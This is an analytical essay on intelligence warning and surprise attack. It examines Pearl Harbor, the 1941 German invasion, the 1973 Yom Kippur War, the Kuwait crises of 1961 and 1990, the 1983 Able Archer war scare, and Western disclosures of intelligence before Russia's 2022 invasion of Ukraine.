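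Nothing has replaced the inspections or the data exchange. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and made no commitments on arms control, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). China has long resisted such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

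Each side can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers from space. But both have warheads in storage and missiles with room for more, and loading those warheads would take far less time than building new missiles. Each side must now estimate by other means whether the other has started loading them.

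## Why have warnings so often failed to stop surprise attacks?

The victim or a friendly government had good evidence that war was close before the attacks on Pearl Harbor and the Soviet Union in 1941, on Israel in 1973 and on Kuwait in 1990. Some officials failed to see what the evidence meant, and others understood it but waited too long to act.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

By the autumn of 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, a source known as Magic. In September Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. In November Magic showed that Tokyo had given its negotiators until the 29th to reach a settlement, after which "things are automatically going to happen". On 27 November the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning".

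Washington let very few people see Magic because officials feared Japan would change its codes, so the commanders in Hawaii knew much less than their superiors. The war warning named the Philippines, the Malay peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. The army commander in Hawaii worried more about sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so guards could watch them, which made the aircraft easier to bomb. On the morning of 7 December, a radar crew saw the Japanese planes coming, but the officer who took their call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

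Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of this failure. She called the clues to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise". Tokyo's question about ships in Pearl Harbor stands out in hindsight, but Tokyo was asking about other ports too. Other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, and earlier false alarms had made Americans less watchful. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win, but Japan's leaders had faced that prospect and decided to fight.

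If noise is the main problem, collecting more information may not help much, because it also brings in more noise. But in his foreword to the book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling also blamed procrastination, disagreements that delay decisions, and people's inability to act until they are sure, by which time it is usually too late.

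### Leaders who had warning and waited

Noise explains the Soviet case less well. By June 1941 Germany had about three million soldiers near the Soviet border, and its aircraft had been photographing Soviet territory for months. Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo sent warnings, and so did the British government. On 17 June Stalin received a report from an agent on the German air force staff saying that preparations for the attack were complete. He wrote an obscenity on it and called the agent a "disinformer".

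Stalin doubted that Hitler would attack the Soviet Union before defeating Britain, and he expected an ultimatum before any attack. He also suspected the British of trying to draw him into their war. German officials encouraged these beliefs by spreading the story that the troops in the east were a cover for an invasion of Britain. Several of the dates that Stalin's agents had given for the attack had passed without one.

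Betts observes in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that Stalin had abundant warning but believed he could avert the German attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. He let his generals alert the frontier forces only on the last night, and even then told those forces not to respond to provocations. Many units had not received the alert when the bombing began.

Betts argues more broadly that the failure usually lies in how governments respond to warnings. Mobilising is expensive, alarms the public and may provoke an enemy who has not yet decided to attack. Stalin had reason to fear provoking Germany, which had declared war on Russia in 1914 two days after Russia ordered general mobilisation. But by June 1941 Hitler had already decided to invade, so Soviet restraint only made the invasion easier.

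Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 supports Betts's argument even more strongly. From mid-July, American satellite images showed Iraq's best divisions gathering near the border, and by the end of the month about 100,000 troops were there. Saddam Hussein had publicly accused Kuwait of damaging Iraq by pumping too much oil. On 25 July Charles Allen, the American intelligence officer responsible for warning, estimated the chance of an Iraqi attack at more than 60 per cent, and on 1 August he warned that one was imminent.

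The photographs of Iraq's build-up were excellent, but they could not show whether Saddam was bluffing. Most senior American officials thought he was threatening Kuwait to get money and higher oil prices. (Many European officials would interpret Russia's build-up in early 2022 in a similar way.) Egypt's president, who had spoken to Saddam, told Washington that Iraq would not attack, and Arab leaders asked for time to settle the quarrel themselves. The United States held a small exercise with the United Arab Emirates and sent Saddam a conciliatory message. Kuwait kept most of its small army in barracks to avoid provoking him.

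### October 1973

According to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike the interior of Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. In early October 1973 both armies massed at the front, but the agency still rated war as unlikely and interpreted the Egyptian movements as an exercise. By 5 October most of its senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Ministers did not know this because they saw only the agency's official estimate.

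At 3.50 the next morning a telephone call woke the prime minister, Golda Meir. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had just met in London with his best Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, an aide to President Sadat. Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at "99 percent", according to the report translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*. He was not certain because Sadat could change his mind even with his "finger on the button". Marwan said Egypt would bridge the Suez Canal and advance about 10 kilometres while Syria attacked the Golan Heights, and he confirmed that the attack would grow out of a large exercise.

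After the call, Israeli officials, who had considered an attack a "low probability", became nearly certain of it, and Israel began calling up its reserves, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to bomb Syria first, but Meir's government refused because it feared international condemnation (Kerstein 2021, *Israel Knew of Imminent Attack Before Yom Kippur War, Did Not Strike*). Marwan had said the attack would come towards evening, but it came at about two in the afternoon, when most of the reserves were still on their way.

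Deception had helped to sustain the theory. An Israeli army investigation after the war found that Egypt and Syria knew how heavily Israel relied on judging whether they were deterred. They therefore supplied plenty of false information about their fear of Israel, according to the BESA Center (2020). Cameras cannot easily expose this kind of deception, because the false information was about what Arab leaders thought, and the tanks remained in plain view.

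### How much an alarm is worth

Israeli leaders had heard similar warnings before. In November 1972 Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told ministers that the chance of Egypt trying to cross the canal was "close to zero", and Sadat drew back, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. The sources may well have been right that Sadat gave the order, since he could have cancelled it afterwards.

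In spring 1973 new reports said that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, prepared for war. Zeira again disagreed, and no attack came. The usual account is that Israel spent millions of dollars calling up reservists, which made its leaders reluctant to do so again in October. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes this. Using records of the discussions, it argues that Israel called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade, and that the preparations for war were mostly for the longer term. If so, the alarm cost much less than people have supposed. It could still have damaged Israel's judgement in October, because Zeira had played down two alarms and been right both times.

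Even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that an enemy prepares an attack in one month out of 200, and that alarms sound in 90 per cent of such months and 10 per cent of the others. Over 200 months, the system will produce on average 0.9 correct alarms and 19.9 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms will be correct. The table shows how better sensors and deception affect that percentage.

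| | Alarms in months of preparation | Alarms in other months | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90% | 10% | 4% |
| Sensors that miss less | 99% | 10% | 5% |
| Sensors that give fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 31% |
| The same, but the enemy stages exercises | 90% | 3% | 13% |
| The same, but the enemy also hides real preparations | 60% | 3% | 9% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth helps a great deal, but catching nearly every preparation barely helps, because false alarms still far outnumber true ones. An enemy can respond to better sensors by holding exercises and concealing its preparations. Egypt repeatedly called up and released reservists in 1973, which made the real preparations look routine. In the numerical example, exercises and concealment together undo most of the gain, and the system misses four in ten preparations instead of one in ten.

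A second, independent source makes an alarm much more credible. If two sources each have the original error rates and both sound an alarm, the chance of attack rises from 4 to 29 per cent. If both rely on the same rumour, the second adds nothing. An alarm is also more credible during a crisis. If the crisis leads the enemy to prepare an attack in one month out of ten, a single alarm from the original system means a 50 per cent chance of attack.

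Even a 4 per cent chance of attack may justify mobilising. If mobilising would prevent all the extra damage that surprise causes, it makes sense at every alarm as long as that damage would exceed about 23 times the cost of mobilising. The damage might be that great for a small country with a large army on its border. But a government that followed this rule would mobilise needlessly more than 20 times for each real attack, and few governments could keep their voters' patience that long.

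*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies a more elaborate model to Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's central choice as whether to alert her superiors now or wait for better evidence. The right answer depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving. Israel waited in October 1973 until it had a source it trusted, and by then it had about ten hours left before the attack.

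### Warnings that defeat themselves

Some apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings. If a country mobilises in response to a warning, and the enemy sees this and calls off the attack, the warning looks mistaken.

Over 2,000 months, the original system would give 9 correct alarms and 199 false ones. If the country mobilised after every alarm and this deterred six of the nine attacks, observers would see only three attacks follow 208 alarms, a success rate of 1.4 per cent. The system would look about a third as accurate as it was, because mobilisation had prevented most of the attacks it detected. The famous surprise attacks are also a biased sample, since they include only cases in which warning failed to prevent an attack. Betts thinks successes are far more numerous and attract less attention, according to a War Room podcast page. That is plausible, but successes are hard to count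 for the same reason they attract little attention.

Kuwait in 1961 may be one of these successes. On 19 June Britain ended its formal protection of Kuwait but promised military help if the ruler asked for it. Six days later Iraq's leader, Abdul Karim Qasim, claimed Kuwait as Iraqi territory. In March British intelligence had judged an invasion unlikely, but the embassy in Baghdad now reported that tanks were preparing to move south and that the army had requisitioned railway wagons. According to another report, a finance official was drafting a budget that included Kuwait. On 29 June Britain's senior representative in the Gulf warned that Iraq could attack within three days. British forces, which eventually numbered about 7,000, began landing on 1 July, and Iraq did not attack.

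The landing may have deterred Qasim. The British ambassador thought the Iraqi force had turned back, according to Mobley's *UK Indications and Warning*. But British aircraft started looking for the tanks within days and could not find them. Haze spoiled many of the photographs, and in mid-August British intelligence still could not confirm that the tanks had moved south.

Historians can test the deterrence story by checking whether the preparations had another explanation and whether other observers saw them. Kettle (2018) points out in *Learning from British Interventions in the Middle East* that Iraq was getting ready for a military parade on 14 July, which made signs of an invasion harder to identify. The American consul in Basra, near the Kuwaiti border, had seen no troop movements, and an American diplomat calculated that the decrepit railway would need three months to carry the tanks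 south. Even the British foreign secretary, Lord Home, told the Americans in *Message From Foreign Secretary Home to Secretary of State Rusk* that he had no evidence of preparations, though he thought Qasim "so nearly mad" that he might attack anyway.

The British government's motives could also explain why officials accepted weak reports so readily. Partrick (2006), in *Kuwait's Foreign Policy (1961-1977)*, concludes that Iraq posed no direct military threat that summer, and reports a suspicion that Britain hurried to prevent a settlement among Arab states that would have reduced its influence. This suspicion does not show that officials invented the reports.

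A second alarm in December 1961 offers a rough comparison. British troops had left in October, and a smaller Arab League force had replaced them. New reports described small arms shipments and paratroopers arriving in southern Iraq. This time the British sent a reconnaissance aircraft over the area before deciding whether to land troops. After seeing its photographs, British intelligence discounted most of the reports, and the cabinet secretary complained about "alarmist bazaar rumors". Britain did mobilise ships in the Gulf, which may have deterred an attack, but the photographs suggest there was little to deter. That makes the similar reports from June less believable.

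On the present evidence, the British landing probably did not stop an invasion that was about to begin, though it may have discouraged Qasim from planning one. Mobley and Kettle work mainly from British records, which show what British officials believed about Qasim and much less about what he intended. The best evidence that the landing stopped an invasion would be Iraqi orders showing that Qasim had told his army to invade and then cancelled the plan after the British arrived.

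### Preventing a war or fighting it better

A warning can prevent a war only if it leads the attacker to call off the attack, but it can still help the defender fight if it reaches the troops before the shooting starts.

In his report, Marwan proposed that Israel publish the plan. He thought this might prevent the attack, because Egyptian commanders would then know they had lost surprise. The head of the Mossad suggested doing so. Meir chose quieter diplomacy and asked the United States to tell Egypt and the Soviet Union that Israel knew of the preparations and did not intend to attack, "perhaps to avoid the war", in the words of Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Egypt and Syria attacked a few hours later.

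The warning did help Israel fight. Elazar had already put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front on 5 October. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) treats these steps as sensible risk management. According to JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*, Elazar later said that calling up the reserves 24 or 48 hours earlier would have made the war look different. He did not say it would have prevented the war. An earlier call-up might have persuaded Sadat to wait, as he had in December 1972. But according to Marwan, Egypt expected nothing from diplomacy, so Sadat would still have had his reason to fight.

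Better warning could probably have prevented the raid on Pearl Harbor without preventing the war. The Japanese fleet had orders to turn back if the Americans discovered it early enough, but Japan was also about to attack Malaya and the Philippines. An alert Soviet army would have lost fewer aircraft on the first morning of the German invasion, but Hitler expected to destroy it whether or not it was ready.

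Of the four cases, Kuwait in 1990 offered the best chance of preventing the attack. Saddam faced a weak neighbour, and the United States had no treaty obliging it to defend Kuwait and no large force nearby. A visible American deployment in July might have made him reconsider. Britain had made such a deployment in 1961 on much weaker evidence, because it had promised to help Kuwait, had a plan ready and received a request from Kuwait's ruler. In 1990 Kuwait did not ask for help until the invasion had begun, and Saudi Arabia admitted American combat forces only after Iraq had taken all of Kuwait.

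## Did spies reassure the two sides in the 1983 war scare?

The Soviet commanders of the early 1980s had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941 and did not intend to be surprised again. By 1983 the United States was developing missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles on the ground, and in March of that year President Reagan announced a plan for missile defences. Soviet analysts feared that the two together would let the Americans strike first and survive the retaliation. NATO was also about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviets calculated would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes.

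In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet air units went on alert. Historians still dispute whether Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack. Each alliance had a spy inside the other who might have reassured it. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer of the KGB (the Soviet security and intelligence service) in London, worked secretly for the British. Rainer Rupp worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels and reported to East Germany.

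### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was the last in a series of exercises that NATO held each year. The earlier ones moved thousands of troops, but in Able Archer, staff at headquarters mainly exchanged messages as if a war were under way. The historian Simon Miles describes the 1983 script in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. In it, Soviet troops invade West Germany using chemical weapons, NATO fires nuclear weapons at East European cities, and when this fails to stop the invasion, NATO launches a much larger attack. The staff played this out from 7 to 11 November.

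NATO held the exercise every year but changed it in 1983. A British report of March 1984, reproduced by the National Security Archive (2025), describes new procedures and message formats for the move to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at full alert, but in 1983 they worked up to it from normal readiness, so an eavesdropper would have heard something closer to the start of a real war. Soviet planners also had reason to suspect exercises, since they had used one in 1968 to hide the movement of troops into Czechoslovakia.

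### How RYaN looked for an attack

The KGB already had a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for such an attack. In February 1983, the KGB sent some of its posts abroad a list of signs to look for. Miles found a 1984 version in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Its signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, museums closing to move their treasures, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

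Nearly all of these have innocent explanations. The final list, settled in 1986, had 292 items. If each item appeared by chance in one week out of fifty, about six would appear in an ordinary week.

The reporting rules made this worse. Gordievsky later wrote that KGB posts had to send in alarming information even if their own officers doubted it. He never believed that an attack was coming. Officers in London ignored RYaN until it became clear that Moscow was serious, then sent reports that he thought might have fed the alarm. If readers in Moscow could not see the senders' doubts, reports prompted by their own anxiety would have looked to them like evidence.

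The KGB also wanted a computer to weigh the evidence. Business Insider quotes an American description of a database with "over 40,000 weighted elements", which compared the strength of the two sides. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, so a change in capabilities could lead the model to warn of an attack even if American leaders had no wish to launch one.

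### The evidence for a near miss

Leonard Perroots, who was head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, described the Soviet alert in a January 1989 memorandum. The State Department's *Editorial Note* made the memorandum public in 2021. On the evening of 2 November 1983, Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to attack within 30 minutes. If every regiment did so, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

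Perroots learned of this on 5 November. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence was too thin. He did not yet know about a second alert, in Poland. American analysts reported on 2 December that this alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known about it.

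American ignorance may have helped on this occasion, because knowing what the Soviet units were doing, but not why, might have made an American alert more likely. The Soviet aircraft were probably reacting to an exercise, and Soviet officials could have mistaken an American alert for the preparations that RYaN was meant to find.

The memorandum prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which produced *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), declassified in 2015. After more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, the Board concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely believed that American superiority might lead to a sudden attack. It thought the United States may have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger." It also thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to "preempt or counterattack" a NATO strike. A force preparing only to counterattack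 is much less likely to start a war by mistake than one preparing to preempt.

Some Soviet precautions were expensive. In 1984 the army did not send its trucks to help with the harvest, apparently for the first time since the Second World War. In June that year the CIA's director, William Casey, told Reagan that such costs made Soviet expressions of concern look more genuine. By Fearon's logic, Casey was right to give costly precautions more weight than speeches. But a government preparing for a long and dangerous rivalry might also take such precautions, even if it expected no attack soon.

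The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, complained just after Able Archer that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish" from real deployments. The National Security Archive (2018) found the same complaint in a confidential Soviet General Staff journal from February 1984. An article meant for Soviet officers is better evidence than propaganda for foreigners, although generals in any country have reasons to emphasize threats.

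### Miles's case against it

Miles argues that the story of a near miss depends too heavily on Gordievsky. Gordievsky remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, and concluded from it that Moscow thought the countdown to war might have begun. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives, and KGB officers then in Washington did not remember it. The Soviet air alert is separate evidence, because Gordievsky knew nothing about it, but the units' actions don't show what Soviet leaders believed.

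RYaN was also far from finished. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions" were still to come. A research institute was responsible for the work, and Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence, thought it was a waste of time. It is therefore very unlikely that a computer in Moscow was about to recommend war. RYaN could still have had an effect, because officials could read the reports from abroad without a computer.

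The Warsaw Pact documents show little alarm about Able Archer. East Germany's defence minister told the country's leader in September that the exercise would go much as in previous years. An East German military overview said NATO was rehearsing nuclear war because the exercise required it, not because of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page. However, the minister spoke almost two months before the exercise. The overview is named after a different exercise, though Miles finds that it covers both. These documents also come from Moscow's allies, because most KGB files remain closed.

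Miles has evidence about Moscow too. The first Politburo meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was too ill to attend, but the Politburo had held an emergency meeting without him in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Miles also dates the end of the air alert to 9 November, when the script reached the use of nuclear weapons and a disguised attack would have been most likely. (The title of the American report on Poland can be read as saying that the alert there lasted until the 11th.)

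Several Soviet generals later denied that anyone had expected an attack. They may have been protecting their professional pride, but one of them, General Geli Batenin, gave a specific reason for confidence. He said Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

Andropov's private views also fit this account. In July 1981, when he still ran the KGB, he told the head of the Stasi that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to get their way without fighting.

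### What is still in dispute

In *War Scare*, an exchange of letters, Jones and Barrass (2017) disagree about how threatening the Able Archer exercise looked. Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, pointed out that American troops had taken missiles out to sites in the woods. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replied that nobody had shown this happened during the exercise. The missiles were also an older type that could not reach the Soviet Union, and the first Pershing IIs became operational only in December.

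After Perroots's memorandum came out, Miles (2021) argued in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that it did not prove that any aircraft carried live nuclear weapons, and that an alert opposite a large exercise was not unusual. He did not quote the memorandum's most worrying sentence, about "immediate use", but he repeated the judgement of American analysts in 1984 that Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had expected an attack. The Board had already criticised this reasoning because the analysts had never worked out what precautions a frightened Soviet Union would take, and seemed to assume that units they knew nothing about were not on alert.

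In 2025 the National Security Archive published a CIA study that found Soviet doctrine strongly favored striking first once a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent. This would have made a mistaken belief that NATO was about to attack very dangerous, but it is not evidence that Soviet leaders held that belief. The CIA's analysts wrote in the same study that they did not know how much of the war scare reflected real fear.

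Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's argument but doubts that it proves nuclear rivals are safe from such mistakes. He asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and how powerful a "match" Able Archer was. If the exercise was routine, staying calm through it was easy. He finds it arguably more revealing that, in September of that year, a Soviet duty officer correctly dismissed a satellite system's report of incoming American missiles.

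The evidence best suggests that Soviet leaders feared growing American strength over the coming years, and that their air commanders took precautions during the exercise. There is no good evidence that anyone able to order a nuclear strike considered one. The more realistic danger was that an American officer in Perroots's position would respond to a Soviet alert by putting his own forces on alert.

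### What Gordievsky's warning changed

Gordievsky's reports are sometimes credited with making Able Archer less provocative. Miles writes that the White House kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the military chiefs out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. His source is a 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. But McFarlane told the Board that he did not remember hearing anything about Able Archer. In 2009, according to the National Security Archive, he recalled discussing the Soviet reaction to it with Reagan several times in November 1983. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and even the first contains no claim that Gordievsky was the reason for the change.

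The British government took the warning seriously. In April 1984 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told ministers to consider how to remove the danger that the Soviet Union would misread the West and overreact. She also asked for advice on how to raise the matter with the Americans.

When the British ambassador raised the spy's information in Washington, the State Department's intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical briefing meant, its author said, "to discourage the British". Some American officials discounted the information because they suspected that Britain was using it to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles.

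American analysts also suspected Moscow of faking its fear. Soviet propaganda was warning of war to turn Europeans against the Pershing IIs, and in May 1984 the analysts treated even the KGB's secret instructions as a reflection of that campaign. A year later, they strongly doubted that the Soviets had meant such papers to reach the West, because a government that leaks a secret document cannot control when it arrives or who believes it, and for the same reason a stolen instruction can be more convincing than a speech.

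Gordievsky escaped to Britain in July 1985, and his full account, with KGB documents, reached a limited number of American readers that October. In 1988 an American intelligence estimate accepted that high-level political concern had led to RYaN, but in an annex that very few people could read.

Reagan seems to have reached a similar view much sooner. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. Two days earlier he and his secretary of state had discussed a direct channel to Moscow outside the bureaucracy. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

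McFarlane said in 1988 that Reagan had long planned this shift and that Gordievsky's reports did not cause it. He also said Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending, and that neither possibility should affect American policy. Reagan's diary contradicts the second statement but not the first, since the entry mentions neither Gordievsky nor the exercise. Reagan had other reasons to worry, including a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that had left him "greatly depressed" in October. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the reports strengthened a view he was already forming. Torigian adds that believing in a near miss could push a president towards better relations even if none had occurred.

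### What Rupp reported

Rupp is said to have told East Germany during the exercise that there was "no indication that NATO was preparing for war". Miles treats this as one reason East German officials stayed calm.

The evidence that Rupp reassured the Soviets is weaker than confident retellings suggest. Miles cites Barrass's earlier article and Wolf's memoirs, not a message from November 1983. Jones points out that Rupp, in the interview Barrass used, also said he had been told that "the Russians are really scared". In 2015 Rupp went further, saying the Soviets had been completely convinced that Able Archer was cover for a real strike. Barrass thinks this should be taken with "a good pinch of salt", but the same caution applies to the reassuring half of Rupp's story. Both halves could be true, since a frightened government would have been especially keen to ask him whether an attack was coming.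 The evidence does not show whether his answer reached Soviet leaders or changed their minds, and Miles notes that the KGB and its allies often distrusted each other.

Suppose that Rupp did report seeing no preparations, and that Moscow had put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. If he had a four in five chance of noticing real preparations, his report should have cut that estimate to about 1 per cent. But the Soviets might have suspected that Washington would hide a first strike from its allies. If his chance of noticing was only one in five, even an honest report should have cut the estimate only to about 4 per cent.

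An agent's report can reassure a government that disbelieves its rival's public statements, because the rival did not choose to send the report. But the government must believe that the agent is loyal and would see an attack coming, and the report must reach decision-makers in time. Two years passed before Gordievsky's warning circulated in Washington with the documents that made it convincing. During the exercise, Soviet generals were probably reassured more by NATO's hourly test signal, which they could check themselves, than by agents' reports.

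## What did publishing intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine achieve?

Only a small circle of officials knew about Gordievsky's warning in 1983. When American and British intelligence found in 2021 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, their governments warned Moscow, Kyiv and the allies privately and then told the public. They wanted to deter or at least delay the invasion, discredit any excuse Russia might offer, and help Ukraine and the allies prepare. They failed to deter the invasion, which began on 24 February 2022, but that does not settle whether they achieved their other aims.

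### From private warnings to public ones

In spring 2021, Russia gathered more troops near Ukraine than at any time since 2014, as many as 80,000 by Ukrainian estimates. It withdrew some of them, then held a large exercise with Belarus in September. British officials became worried when important units stayed in Belarus afterwards with large stocks of ammunition, as Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner recount in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (2024).

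Besides tracking troop movements, American agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership, according to American officials. By October the agencies thought that a major attack was likely and that the Russians expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours. When officials briefed President Biden, he reportedly said they could simplify and declassify the information.

Biden first sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow in early November. Putin was away in Sochi, so Burns spoke to him by telephone. Burns and the American ambassador also met Nikolai Patrushev, one of Putin's closest advisers. They told him that they knew of the invasion plans and that the West would respond severely, according to Massicot (2023). Patrushev did not discuss the invasion but looked them in the eye, which Burns took to mean that the Russian army could do what it wanted.

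Massicot writes that the two men told Biden that Moscow had made up its mind. But in December, Biden's national security adviser said Putin had not yet decided. Both accounts could be right if Putin had settled on a plan but could still drop it.

The public releases began in early December 2021, when The Washington Post reported on an American intelligence briefing. According to the briefing, Russia had about 70,000 troops near Ukraine and could have up to 175,000 there for an offensive in early 2022. In January American officials said Russia had sent operatives to fake an attack on its own side in eastern Ukraine. The American and British governments then accused Russia of recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials for a puppet government. On 3 February American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack, using corpses and actors playing mourners. Two weeks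 later Britain's defence ministry published the likely invasion routes, and Russian forces went on to use much the same ones.

### Deterrence and delay

Putin learned from the disclosures only that other governments knew his plans, which made surprise harder and sanctions more likely. As in the earlier examples, suppose that Russia's leaders valued control of Ukraine at 100, put their chance of winning it at 90 per cent and expected to lose 10 in the process, so that war was worth 80 to them. If the disclosures cut that chance to 80 per cent and doubled the expected losses, war was still worth 60, probably more than any concession Ukraine would make. If the leaders had instead put their chance at 30 per cent, with expected losses still at 20, war would have been worth only 10. A better estimate of how hard Ukraine would fight might have deterred them, but the disclosures did not contain one.

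One case can't support the conclusion by Gustafson and colleagues that governments should never treat publishing intelligence as part of a strategy to deter an attack. An attacker that depended more on surprise, or was less sure of winning, might have been deterred.

The idea that the disclosures delayed the invasion rests mainly on dates that passed without an attack. Officials thought Russia might invade on 20 January, then on 16 February, then before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. Putin may have waited each time to make the Americans look foolish. But the December briefing had pointed to early 2022, and Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russian forces would be ready from the second half of February. The timing of the invasion fits both forecasts even if nothing delayed it. Putin also had reason not to spoil the Olympics for China, whose support he wanted. A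 Russian order postponing the attack because of the disclosures would be good evidence, but none is publicly known.

### Spoiling the pretexts

Gustafson and colleagues use the word "prebuttal" for exposing a false story before the other side can tell it. Russia and its allies in eastern Ukraine went ahead with several such stories anyway. On 18 February separatist leaders announced an emergency evacuation of civilians, but data in the video files showed that they had recorded the announcements two days earlier. On 22 February separatists displayed what they said were victims of a Ukrainian bomb, but the investigative group Bellingcat later reported that one skull had a cut typical of an autopsy.

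Few foreign governments believed any of this, and the earlier announcements had given journalists a reason to check. But the fakes were poor, and people exposed them using public material, so some of the fakes would probably have failed without the CIA's help. The disclosures also didn't deprive Putin of an excuse. He recognised the separatist republics on 21 February and told Russians three days later that he was protecting people there from genocide. The disclosures' clearest success was therefore making Russia's story less believable abroad.

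That success depended on the main prediction coming true. When American officials described the planned video, reporters asked for evidence and got none, because publishing it might have exposed the source, so people had to take the government's word. After the invasion made officials more credible, they became less careful about what they released. One told journalists that the intelligence they released about Russia "doesn't have to be solid", since getting ahead of Putin mattered more. Gustafson and colleagues warn that releasing weak intelligence could destroy the trust gained from the earlier disclosures.

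### Why Kyiv, Paris and Berlin had doubts

Many Europeans remembered February 2003, when the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the UN Security Council. The weapons did not exist, and the French and German governments had opposed the war. On 17 February 2022 a later secretary of state, Antony Blinken, described Russia's plans to the same council. He acknowledged that people remembered earlier intelligence that had proved wrong, and said he would gladly accept criticism if Russia did not invade.

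Iraq can explain only part of the disagreement. Nobody doubted in 2022 that Russia had massed troops, whereas the governments' dispute in 2003 was over whether Iraq's weapons existed. The head of French military intelligence later said that his service had followed the build-up closely since the exercise in September. The service expected Russia to wait for better weather if it attacked at all. According to France's chief of defence staff, French analysts thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options.

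French analysts were right that invading Ukraine would bring Russia heavy losses. By August 2023 American officials put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the analysts had assumed that Putin foresaw such losses too and so would not invade, and material from their allies changed their minds only on the evening before the invasion. Their director reportedly lost his post a month later.

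Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to, and that "thousands" of scenarios were possible. American officials had said much the same in December. But just before the invasion, Kahl reportedly told Burns that it was not going to happen. He was in Ukraine for talks when it began, and his own side had to evacuate him. Kahl later pointed out that diplomacy had still been going on and that the Americans and British had got earlier dates wrong.

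Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also thought an invasion would be irrational, and one of his intelligence advisers believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Zelensky had another reason to play down the danger and object to publishing the American intelligence, even if he believed it. If people fled and investors panicked, Russia could damage Ukraine without attacking. In January he asked Biden to tone down the public warnings, and estimates of their economic cost ran to more than $15 billion.

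### What the warning did for Ukraine and the allies

Ukraine's government privately received more detail than the public did. Burns flew to Kyiv in January and told Zelensky that Russia planned to seize the airport at Hostomel, just outside the capital. But Ukraine still assessed that the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Donbas, where fighting had gone on since 2014. The commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster, but political objections held him back. Russian troops achieved tactical surprise when they landed at Hostomel on the first morning of the invasion, and in the north they initially outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1.

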